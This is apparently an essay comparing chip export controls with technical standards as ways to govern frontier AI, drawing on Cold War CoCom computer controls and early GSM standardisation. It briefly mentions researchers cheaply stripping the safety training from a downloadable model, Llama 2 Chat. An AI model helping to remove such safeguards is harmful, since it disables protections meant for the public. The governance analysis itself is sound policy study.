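# Controlling Compute or Writing Standards: Two Routes to Shaping Frontier AI

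## What compute control and standards authorship are, and what each can act on

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, supplied by specialised chips in data centres. A technical standard is a published specification of how a product or process must work, or how to test or manage it. Governments and companies that want to make advanced AI safer can act through either one. Compute control means deciding who may buy, hold or rent advanced chips, and on what conditions. Standards authorship means deciding what a technical standard contains.

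Compute control and standards authorship were both in use before they were applied to AI. Western governments restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and committees of engineers later decided how strongly mobile phones would encrypt calls. The concern now is with frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at their time, and with dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make biological weapons. What each instrument can act on largely determines which one constrains those capabilities more reliably and when each depends on the other.

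### Training, running and the chips behind both

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a developer passes enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, means using the weights to compute an output from an input.

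One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular models give so many answers that running models uses most AI compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of that share from the chip designer Nvidia (80 to 90 percent) and Amazon's cloud business (90 percent). Running a single copy of a model, however, may take only a few dozen chips. Outsiders can therefore notice the industrial operation needed to train a frontier model, but they mostly can't notice someone running a stolen or downloaded copy.

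Developers buy compute on this scale because it has reliably produced better models. A model's error on its training task falls smoothly, along a power law, as developers increase the model's size, data and compute. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. The laws predict particular skills less well, and those can appear suddenly. Between 2010 and early 2023, the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months, according to the data that Sastry and colleagues use, while the computing power that a dollar could buy took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by spending more and wiring more chips together.

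The chips come from a short chain of firms. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print a chip's finest circuit patterns onto silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, builds those machines.

The physics largely explains why ASML has no competitor. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) gives the company's own account. Light of a shorter wavelength draws finer features, and EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Almost everything absorbs it, so the machine must produce and use it in a vacuum. The light source strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, hitting each droplet twice, to create a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. ASML started its EUV programme in 1997 and shipped prototypes in 2006. The first phone with EUV-made chips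 went on sale in 2019, thirteen years later than the programme's founding manager had predicted.

Supply from this one maker remains tight. ASML aimed to build at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026, 36 percent more than the year before, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine*. Even so, Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that demand is on course to exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028. A government that wants a rival supply chain faces a delay that more spending can only partly shorten.

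Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. By Epoch AI's count, the same five held 63 percent at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable models, rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies, so a handful of suppliers could cut them off.

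### Why chips suit a licensing officer

Governments usually control chips through export licences, each of which permits the sale of a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. The government publishes a list of controlled items and defines each by technical measurements. An exporter whose product meets a definition must apply for a licence before shipping, and shipping without one is an offence. Officials may approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on resale.

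Sastry and colleagues argue that compute lends itself to this kind of control because of four properties. It is detectable: a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling, and it needs a large building, a power connection and permits. It is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot spend the same processing time. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, and can therefore write a rule with a number in it. And its supply chain is concentrated, which leaves few firms to supervise. The authors rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same scale:

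| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they come with caveats. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding one does not reveal what its chips are computing, and most large data centres do work unrelated to AI. Still, the contrast with algorithms holds up well, because once a researcher publishes a method, anyone can copy it at almost no cost and without going through customs.

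*The LLM Mirage* (2026) attributes the popularity of compute control to its convenience for regulators. Export agencies already write rules as thresholds and enforce them through shipment licences, an approach that suits chips. The paper argues that scaling laws then gave agencies a single number for how advanced a model is, although the real causes of capability are far more complicated. This does not refute Sastry and colleagues, who never claim that compute alone determines capability. But it does show that whether officials can control chips is a separate question from whether controlling chips controls the danger, a distinction that advocates sometimes miss.

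### How a standard comes about

People often invoke standards for frontier AI without making clear which kind they have in mind, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out. Some standards describe a product: the dimensions of a shipping container, or the signals with which a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network. Others describe how an organisation should manage something, such as quality or information security. Six bodies recur in the history of computing and communications:

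- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, with governments as its members and companies taking part.
- The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) writes telecommunications standards for Europe, and its members include companies as well as public authorities.
- The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) unites regional standards bodies, ETSI among them, to write the specifications for mobile networks.
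- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open community of engineers that writes the internet's core protocols.
- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies and works closely with a sister organisation for electrical technology, the IEC.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that writes technical standards and guidance, some of them binding on federal agencies.

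Procedures differ, but usually a company, a national body or a group of engineers proposes a piece of work. If enough members of the standards body support it, a working group of experts drafts a text, circulates it, collects objections and redrafts. The members then vote or declare consensus, and the body publishes the result. Consensus does not mean unanimity (Cihon 2019, *Standards for AI Governance*), and small changes to the wording often win over the remaining objectors. The published standard is only a document until companies adopt it by building their products or running their operations to match.

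### How a standard comes to bind

Most standards are formally voluntary, so how much they constrain anyone depends on the incentives to comply. Cihon divides standards on this basis. Network standards more or less enforce themselves. A phone that departs from the common protocol can't call other phones, so each maker gains by conforming as long as the others do. Economists call this a coordination game. What Cihon calls enforced standards deal with harm to third parties, such as pollution. Every factory would like the others to pay for filters while it saves the money. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a standard has little effect unless somebody rewards compliance or punishes noncompliance.

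AI safety standards mostly address the same kind of problem as pollution standards, in which one party's choices harm others. A developer that skips a costly test for dangerous capabilities saves time, but if the omission leads to disaster, other people bear most of the harm. Telecommunications companies adopt standards mainly so that their systems work together, but an AI developer has no such reason to run the test.

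Other pressures can lead companies to follow a standard. Public buyers can write it into their contracts, as the US Department of Defense does when it buys software. Legislators can cite a standard and either require compliance or give an advantage to those who comply. The European Union does the latter with harmonised standards. Once officials have cited one, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding EU law. Following a recognised standard can also help a company defend itself in court and lower its insurance premiums. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes AI standards as the groundwork for a market in which insurers, investors and buyers can price risk, because standards turn vague technical risks into financial ones.

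All of these pressures require some way of telling who complies. Conformity assessment is the testing, audit or declaration by which a company shows that a product meets a standard. An independent auditor may issue a certificate, or the company may declare that it complies and answer to a regulator if the declaration proves false. A company that assesses its own product knows the most about it but also has the strongest incentive to overlook its faults.

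Trade law spreads standards further, because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. This duty has limits that matter for AI safety. According to Cihon, it covers products and related processes but not fundamental research, it lets governments depart from international standards for urgent reasons of safety or national security, and few disputes under it have succeeded.

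### The case for standards, and who gets to write them

Cihon nonetheless thinks that standards are among the best tools available for governing AI across borders. Standards can spread safe practices, and rival laboratories and states may trust each other more if they follow the same published rules. The bodies that write standards already exist, give weight to technical expertise and know how to settle disagreements among specialists. A standard required in one large market can also spread to others. A multinational company that must meet it there often finds it cheaper to meet it everywhere, and then has a motive to lobby for the same rule to bind its competitors. After the United States restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, the American chemical company DuPont pressed for a global ban.

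Cihon's main evidence is how widely ISO standards have been adopted. By 2017 companies in nearly 160 countries held certificates for ISO's information-security standard. Its environmental standard had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. These figures show that firms will pay substantial sums to meet a voluntary standard, but they do not measure how much pollution fell, and Cihon acknowledges that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems. He also admits that standards for safety in basic AI research had no precedent and that market forces alone would not produce them. In 2019 the leading laboratories most concerned with these safety risks were largely absent from the standards committees.

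The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied who prevails in standards committees. They surveyed more than two thousand firms and conducted over two hundred interviews about the international accounting standards body and about ISO and the IEC, which together produce 85 percent of international standards for manufactured goods. Their summary in The Regulatory Review, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), describes standard-setting as a highly political process conducted in technical language, in which conflicts of interest are common and states play little part.

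In their account, the countries that win those conflicts are the ones whose companies learn early what is on the agenda and then present a common position, not necessarily those with the most economic power. That depends on how well national organisations pass information down and reconcile interests before the international meeting. American institutions do this well in finance and badly in product standards, while European institutions do the reverse, so American interests tend to prevail in accounting rules and European interests in product rules. The book's chapter on ISO and the IEC, *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, stresses the reward for early, uncontested involvement.

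If that is right, strength in one route does not carry over to the other. The United States is home to the leading chip designers and the five companies that own most AI compute, but its delegates can't use this to win an argument in an ISO working group. The finding comes from bodies that work through national delegations, so it may not apply to others such as the IETF, which is open to individual engineers. Governments may have little influence over the drafting, but they can do a great deal to make the finished text binding.

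### Who can build, and what builders must do

Compute control limits capability, because whoever controls chips decides who can build advanced AI and how much of it. Effective standards shape behaviour by setting what those builders must do.

A developer with all the chips it wants might produce a model that turns out to help users break into computer systems. If the developer is American and trains its models in the United States, no chip has crossed a border, so there is no export licence to withdraw. If it is a foreign company with a licence, the licence mainly fixes who holds the chips and where, not how a model behaves. A government could cut off the developer's future chip supply, which would hamper its next model, but the present one already exists and running a copy takes very little compute. A standard can address the fault directly by requiring a test for this ability before release,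 defining what counts as failure and prescribing safeguards.

A standard can do so only if its writers know what to prescribe. In an essay in the magazine Asterisk, an Anthropic employee concedes that "nobody knows how to train a model that will consistently refuse" harmful requests, and recommends testing for dangerous abilities in the meantime. Testing can find a problem but doesn't fix it. The developer also needs a reason to comply with the standard.

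The main attraction of compute control is that it works even on developers that ignore every standard. If a developer sells nothing to public buyers, carries no insurance and works in a country whose courts and regulators leave it alone, none of the pressures that make standards binding apply to it. It still cannot train a frontier model without thousands of chips.

Refusing such a developer new chips does not make it harmless, because it keeps the chips it already has. It can also build on somebody else's work. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used $200 and one chip to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released for download. Some specialised models also need much less compute than general ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task after fewer than 10²³ operations of training, about a hundredth of the compute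 used to train a general model such as GPT-4. A comparable model for designing pathogens might escape any control aimed at industrial quantities of chips.

The obvious remedy is to combine the two routes. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could grant large amounts of compute only to developers who submit audit results, and could withdraw access after a violation. Loss of access to chips would then be the penalty, and a standard would define what the audit checks. Each route depends on the other, since such a regime, as the Asterisk essay puts it, "is only as good as the standards it enforces".

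### Four tests

Each later section ends by applying the same four tests, so that readers can compare episodes as different as a Cold War embargo and an AI testing guideline.

A measure's reach is the set of relevant actors it binds, including unwilling ones. An export licence binds even unwilling foreign buyers, but not domestic companies. A voluntary standard may spread to 160 countries even if the one developer that matters does not adopt it.

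Precision is how closely the thing being controlled tracks the danger. Several AI laws impose extra duties on the basis of training compute, and Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, object that this measures the wrong thing. They compare a heavy pickup truck that careful drivers take through town at 10 miles per hour with small Fiats that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90. The truck is more powerful, but the Fiats are the greater risk. Similarly, they argue, a small model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large one in a laboratory. The objection is strong for bias, errors and everyday misuse, but weaker for the dangers at issue here, since Frazier and Reddie accept that compute may be a rough proxy for capability in areas such as autonomous science and synthetic biology. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that a count of training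 compute also misses the extra capability developers can get from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each task.

Enforcement covers detecting breaches and penalizing offenders. Under compute controls, inspectors can count chips and prosecutors can charge smugglers. Breaches of a standard may be discovered only through an audit, a whistleblower or an accident, and penalties can range from losing a certificate to exclusion from a market.

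Durability is how long a measure works before technical change or politics undoes it. For compute control, the main threat is better algorithms. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 10²⁵ in two years at the slowest rate, and less than 3 × 10²² at the fastest. Sastry and colleagues counter that the most capable models will still need the most compute for as long as scaling pays off, so regulators can keep track of the leaders even as older capabilities come to need less. Compute control may therefore last a long time if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, but if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as knowing enough to make a pathogen, the control weakens every year as more people can afford to reach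 that level.

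## Cold War export controls on computers, 1949 to 2006

The longest record of compute control comes from the Cold War. From 1949 the United States and its allies limited which computers the Soviet bloc could buy, and after the Soviet Union collapsed they kept restricting sales of the most powerful machines to countries such as China, India and Russia. The Soviet bloc had more weapons, and Western governments relied on better technology to make up the difference. Computers helped to design nuclear warheads, break codes and track submarines, so an adversary without good computers would, in theory, do these things later or less well.

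### How CoCom worked

The allies coordinated their licensing through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris in January 1950. By 1989, according to the political scientist Mastanduno, it included every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the founders had ever put their understanding in writing.

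American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with the East came to about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that exported embargoed goods, but it never carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

CoCom kept three lists, for munitions, for nuclear materials and for industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. Computers fell under the industrial list, which had three grades. Members could sell goods in the least restricted grade if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale, and goods in the next grade up to a quota. They needed an exception to sell the most sensitive goods. CoCom published none of this, although outsiders could infer most of the industrial list from the national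 lists that some members published. OTA reports a suggestion that publicity might have forced some members to leave, because of opposition at home or conflicts with their own laws.

A firm that wanted an exception applied to its own government, which took the request to CoCom in Paris. Delegates met weekly and decided unanimously, so one objection could stop a sale, but they seldom used this power. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, CoCom refused 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. Yet American firms generated about half of all requests, largely because they led the world in computers. Computers made up between 50 and 66 percent of the value of approved exceptions each year from 1973 to 1977. Governments often kept awkward cases away from the committee, so the low refusal rate doesn't show how many sales the prospect of a veto deterred. According to the National Academies, the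 United States persuaded its partners to adopt a no-exceptions policy after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

CoCom left enforcement entirely to its members. It could not fine a company or sanction a government, and a member could override a refusal by declaring a national interest, which happened about a dozen times in thirty years. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, puts the permanent staff at about a dozen and the annual budget at roughly $500,000. CoCom had no computer system before 1976. The United States went further than CoCom by claiming authority over American goods even after their first sale, so a French firm needed a new licence from Washington to resell an American machine. Some European officials suspected that American delays were meant to help American competitors.

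### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machine tools and the computers that controlled them. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB approached a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, which took the enquiry to Toshiba's subsidiary Toshiba Machine. The Soviet navy wanted to cut smoother propellers, which would make its submarines quieter and harder to track.

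Toshiba Machine sold four milling machines in 1981 for $17.4 million. Each stood two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes, moved its cutting tools along nine axes at once and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computerised controllers and software. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, with five axes each, for $10.7 million.

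CoCom's rules forbade the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's trade ministry that it was shipping a two-axis model, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controller was for this simpler machine. Both companies got approval, and because the rules allowed two-axis machines, CoCom's members had nothing to veto. The system depended on exporters describing their goods truthfully to their own governments.

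Accounts differ on how the sales came to light. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki tried to blackmail the companies and then wrote to CoCom. In another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the cause back to the sales. The affair became a public scandal only in 1987, about six years after the first sale. According to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*, a law firm that investigated for Toshiba found that machine tools had been disguised, whistleblowers silenced and records burned.

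Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Two executives of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned, and a member of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be very useful, but even the lowest figure is about 35 times Toshiba Machine's price.

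Although the affair was a failure of enforcement, it also made export controls politically safer for a while. A 1987 report by the National Academy of Sciences had encouraged those in Washington who wanted looser rules, but the scandal then set them back (Multinational Monitor, 1987).

### What the embargo did to Soviet computing

Soviet engineers responded to the West's lead partly by copying its computers. The Riad mainframes reproduced IBM's 360 and 370 series, and the Agat personal computer reproduced the Apple II, according to press reports that Wrubel cites. Copying saved research money and gave engineers a proven design, but it meant starting after the original was on sale. They still had to make the parts, which was the harder problem.

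The evidence on high-performance computing contradicts Wrubel's belief that Soviet acquisitions were narrowing the Western lead daily in nearly every key technology. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, found few cases in which a country of concern had covertly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. The Elbrus-2, the most powerful machine that Soviet industry put into series production, appeared in the mid-1980s and reached 94 million floating-point operations per second (Mflops) with ten processors. The American Cray-1 of 1976 had a theoretical peak of 160 Mflops. *Building on the Basics* judged the controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations".

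That verdict probably gives the controls too much credit. The embargo kept Soviet laboratories from buying a Cray, but it doesn't explain why Soviet industry couldn't build a comparable machine. Goodman and colleagues themselves describe a weak microelectronics industry that could not make individual processors to the world standard. Soviet designers tried to compensate by joining many modest processors together and explored an unusual variety of designs, but few became machines that ordinary users could work with.

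Like the Soviet Union, India faced export restrictions and lacked suitable chip factories. The Indian Weather Bureau had a Cray from 1986, but the attached safeguards prevented other scientists from using it. Indian engineers turned to processors that anyone could buy, and in 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, with 64 processors and a peak of 1,500 Mflops, about 16 times that of the Elbrus-2. The comparison is imperfect because commercial chips had improved a great deal since the Elbrus-2, but it suggests that restrictions alone need not keep a country as far behind as the Soviet Union was.

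Russian supercomputing collapsed after the controls loosened in the early 1990s, which also suggests that the economy, and not only the embargo, had held it back. Nearly all the Soviet-era projects ended or ran out of money, and the makers of the most powerful domestic machine built four before paying customers disappeared. Most likely, the embargo and the Soviet economy's problems compounded each other. The embargo hurt because Soviet industry had no good substitute for what it was denied, and it would have hurt a buyer with a healthy chip industry much less.

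### Turning computing power into a number

Until the mid-1980s, American exporters needed a licence to sell almost any computer to a communist country, so officials had little need to define a supercomputer. By then, manufacturers around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the United States dropped the licence requirement for models such as the IBM PC-XT. Officials therefore had to distinguish harmless computers from those that would still need a licence.

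Supercomputer export controls initially identified machines by name. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan, the two countries that made supercomputers, jointly controlled exports of the ten or so fastest models. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers complained that decisions were arbitrary. After Congress demanded a definition, the Commerce Department proposed in 1988 to define a supercomputer as any machine capable of at least 160 Mflops, the peak speed of the Cray-1.

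In June 1990 CoCom adopted a more general measure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter calculates it by taking the rate at which each computing element in a machine can work, adjusting for the length of the numbers it handles, and combining the results, with a small allowance for how quickly data moves inside the machine. One MTOPS is roughly one Mflops, but CTP also counts operations that are not floating-point, so it can rate both office computers and supercomputers. It does not take account of software or the buyer's purpose.

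Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) was in effect a small technical standard, a published method of measurement on which the whole licensing system depended. The two routes to influence were already connected, because officials could not set a threshold until there was an agreed way to measure a computer's performance.

The threshold then rose quickly. These are the main steps, which from 1996 apply to a group of about fifty countries that includes China, India and Russia:

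| From | Level above which controls applied (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the executive branch for Congress, followed these changes closely. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the government had revised the control threshold seven times since 1993, raising it nearly a thousandfold.

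Some of the early limits were out of date almost as soon as officials wrote them. In an appendix to *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a group advising the National Academies concluded that fixed thresholds for supercomputers had become obsolete and suggested indexing them. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's workstations, essentially powerful desktop machines, now exceeded it.

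### What makes a computer controllable

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense departments wanted a better way to choose the number, and Goodman and colleagues proposed one. They argued that export controls on computers make sense only if three premises hold: some important military problems require high-performance computers, some countries of concern can use such computers for those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. The policy has no purpose if either of the first two is false, and no effect if the third is false.

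The third premise led them to a list of features that make a computer hard to control:

- It is small enough to move easily and needs no special cooling or power supply.
- It is a few years old, so that a second-hand market exists.
- Its owner can add processors without help from the manufacturer.
- Many units are in use. Vendors' estimates of how many they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand.
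- Dealers sell it, so no single company follows it from factory to customer.
- The basic version is cheap. Below about half a million dollars, university departments could buy one from their own budgets.

Silicon Graphics' Challenge machines had most of these features, while a traditional Cray had almost none. A customer could buy a small Challenge that was under the limit for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, and later add enough processors to exceed it. The manufacturer might know where the machine was but not how many processors it had.

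The study estimated that the most powerful uncontrollable computers in mid-1995 were rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Any limit below that would burden honest exporters without stopping anyone else. The study also found that one group of military applications started at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000, so a sensible limit lay between the uncontrollable machines and the applications worth protecting. But it forecast that uncontrollable machines would reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997, closing the gap below the first group within about two years, and would pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

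Better methods tend to reduce the computing power needed to solve a given military problem, as they do with AI models, while the computing power anyone can buy keeps rising. Once freely sold machines are powerful enough for an application, export controls can no longer restrict it. New applications that need more power may appear, but regulators can't count on that.

Critics thought the government relaxed the controls too early. GAO's *Export Controls* testimony of September 1998 suggested that countries such as China could not buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction. This is a fair objection to the claim that competitors would take the sale, but it doesn't fully answer the Stanford argument, which was mainly that buyers could get Western machines through dealers and second-hand markets despite the controls.

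### How quickly a fixed limit falls behind

Suppose that a limit stands at *L* and the fastest machine freely on sale rates *P*. If performance doubles every *d* months, the limit lasts *d* × log₂(*L*/*P*) months. The limit of August 2000 makes a convenient example. It stood at 28,000 MTOPS when, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the fastest mass-market processor rated between 3,000 and 4,000. Taking 3,500, letting the ratings of several processors simply add up, and doubling processor speed every 18 to 24 months gives these results:

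| Processors in the machine | Rating in August 2000 (MTOPS) | Doublings needed | Time until it reaches 28,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,500 | 3 | 4.5 to 6 years |
| 2 | 7,000 | 2 | 3 to 4 years |
| 4 | 14,000 | 1 | 1.5 to 2 years |
| 8 | 28,000 | 0 | None |

A limit that seems years out of reach for a single chip leaves no margin for a machine with eight of them. Officials knew this, and they chose 28,000 because they expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. That left a margin of about 8 percent, or two to three months of progress at these rates.

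Chip performance that doubles every 18 to 24 months becomes 16 to 40 times higher over eight years, which explains only part of the thousandfold rise in the limits since 1993. Most of the rest probably came from manufacturers putting more processors into each machine and from officials raising limits they had left too low.

### Clusters

Instead of buying a single machine with eight processors, a buyer could build a cluster, which is a set of ordinary computers joined by a network. Software splits a problem among the computers, passes intermediate results between them and assembles the answer. Every component can fall below the export limit while the cluster as a whole exceeds it. Goodman and colleagues wrote that "a collection of computers is only as controllable as its most controllable component", and most clusters had no controllable component, because the processors and networking equipment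 were on general sale and some of the software was free on the internet.

By 2000 engineers had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. Lawrence Livermore, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective because it assessed machines individually. GAO recommended that a panel of experts look for alternatives, and suggested that NIST, the US standards agency, might take part because of its expertise in evaluating computers.

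Clusters did have weaknesses. The networks joining their computers were ten to a hundred times slower than the connections inside a supercomputer. This hardly matters when each part of a problem can run alone, as in image analysis, but it matters a lot in weather prediction, where the parts must constantly exchange data. Adding up the ratings of a cluster's processors therefore overstates what it can do. Livermore thought good clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best comparable supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, stressed that running a cluster was harder than building one.

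These weaknesses divided the US government. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 found that clusters did not match stand-alone supercomputers and therefore did not justify lifting controls on every class of computer. The State Department replied that clusters could do the same job in the vast majority of applications, and noted that Los Alamos and Livermore were themselves moving to them. The State Department's argument was stronger, since a country that wants a weapon will tolerate some inefficiency. But GAO was also right that raising the limit would let such a country avoid that inefficiency.

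The decision to raise the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS rested on a poor forecast. In his report to Congress, the President predicted that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would come close to that figure. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The threshold had lagged behind the market for most of a decade, but it was now higher than the market justified.

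### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom ended in 1994, after the collapse of its main adversary, the Soviet Union. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was established in 1996 and had 33 members by 2002, including Russia. Members agree by consensus on a list of goods that deserve special scrutiny and report to one another, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. No member can veto another's sale, whereas a CoCom member could block another's exception. Any Wassenaar member can still hold up a change to the common list.

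The Wassenaar Arrangement did little to restrain a determined exporter, as the United States showed in January 2002 when it raised its own limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the Wassenaar level stood at 28,000. GAO reports that other members complained. The Commerce Department replied that it had only widened an exception for certain countries and had not changed the formal control level. For a company selling a 100,000-MTOPS machine to China, the effect was the same as raising that level. Wassenaar's members revised their list that December, and the United States completed the change a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

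Most members wanted to stop controlling computers. American officials refused, partly because a 1998 US law required them to use MTOPS, a measure that government and industry experts by then considered invalid. The United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance in 2006. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress that January, Fergusson (2006) counted both clusters and single machines as high-performance computers.

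### The controls against the four tests

CoCom's controls restricted the Soviet Union without its agreement because nearly all the countries that made the best computers were members or, like Sweden and Switzerland, cooperated informally. After 1990, the same rules no longer constrained buyers who could assemble what they needed from parts. The rules still covered the largest single machines, but demand for those was low. In 2001, exporters applied for only 16 licences at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the Commerce Department approved all but one.

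The controls were imprecise throughout. CTP measured theoretical speed, while many military systems depended more on communications between computers. The government also never worked out which levels of computing power mattered. In 1998 GAO found that, except for nuclear weapons, officials had not identified how particular countries might use high-performance computers or at what performance levels. In 2000 the President's justification for a higher limit mentioned 22 military uses, although *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) had listed 172 that ran at or below that limit. By 2002 machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the US Defense Department's own computing needs, so the limit covered very little of what it was supposed to protect.

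Enforcement depended heavily on the kind of machine. A supercomputer of the 1980s needed the manufacturer's engineers to install and maintain it, and these engineers also kept watch for the government. Licences could also require round-the-clock surveillance, software that logged the machine's activity, or limits on who could enter the room. These measures were impractical for thousands of workstations. In China, where the government decided when American inspectors could visit, more than 700 checks on exported computers were outstanding in early 2002. In the earlier Toshiba case, a false description had got even a machine two storeys high past the controls.

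The controls lasted about 35 years, while powerful computers were rare, bulky and made by a few firms. Once supercomputers could be built from mass-market processors, officials had to keep revising the limit. Engineers had already built clusters that exceeded the August 2000 limit before it took effect. The designers of AI chip thresholds faced the same problem two decades later.

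## How mobile phone standards fixed the strength of encryption, 1982 to 2023

Export officials had needed a standard way to rate computers before they could limit sales. In mobile telephony, export rules instead limited what a standard could contain. The standard was GSM, the digital phone system that European engineers began planning in 1982. *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007), from the operators' trade association GSMA, reports that the industry built on GSM served more than 2.5 billion people in 218 countries and territories by 2007. The GSM committees chose the encryption along with the radio signals, so a small group of engineers and officials decided how hard it would be to eavesdrop on all those people.

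### How GSM came to bind phone makers

A new phone system is hard to start because manufacturers won't pay to develop equipment without customers, and operators can't open a network without equipment. Stephen Temple, a British official, led the drafting of an agreement to break this deadlock, and fifteen operators from thirteen countries signed it in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987. According to Temple's account in Ericsson's *All agreed*, a company history, the operators promised that their next networks would follow one agreed standard and open in 1991. Manufacturers could then plan for a large market with a known opening date.

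Governments had settled the basic technology that May. France held out longest and gave in after the other delegations, for the sake of appearances, accepted a few minor French proposals. The European Community reserved radio spectrum for GSM by directive. According to Hillebrand (2007), in *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development*, operators signed ten contracts for network equipment in autumn 1988, but the first commercial networks opened only in 1992. Temple (2007), in *GSM MOU*, credits the coordinated purchasing with persuading suppliers to invest. He adds that the German operator Mannesmann did most to get phones built, because it had no choice.

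After the memorandum bound operators, European law bound equipment makers. In the *Council Directive of 29 April 1991*, the Council of the European Communities told member states to allow phones and other terminals on the market only if they met its requirements. Harmonised standards are normally voluntary, and the directive left them so for user safety. It made them mandatory for the use of radio spectrum and for working with the network, because equipment could generally meet those requirements in only one way.

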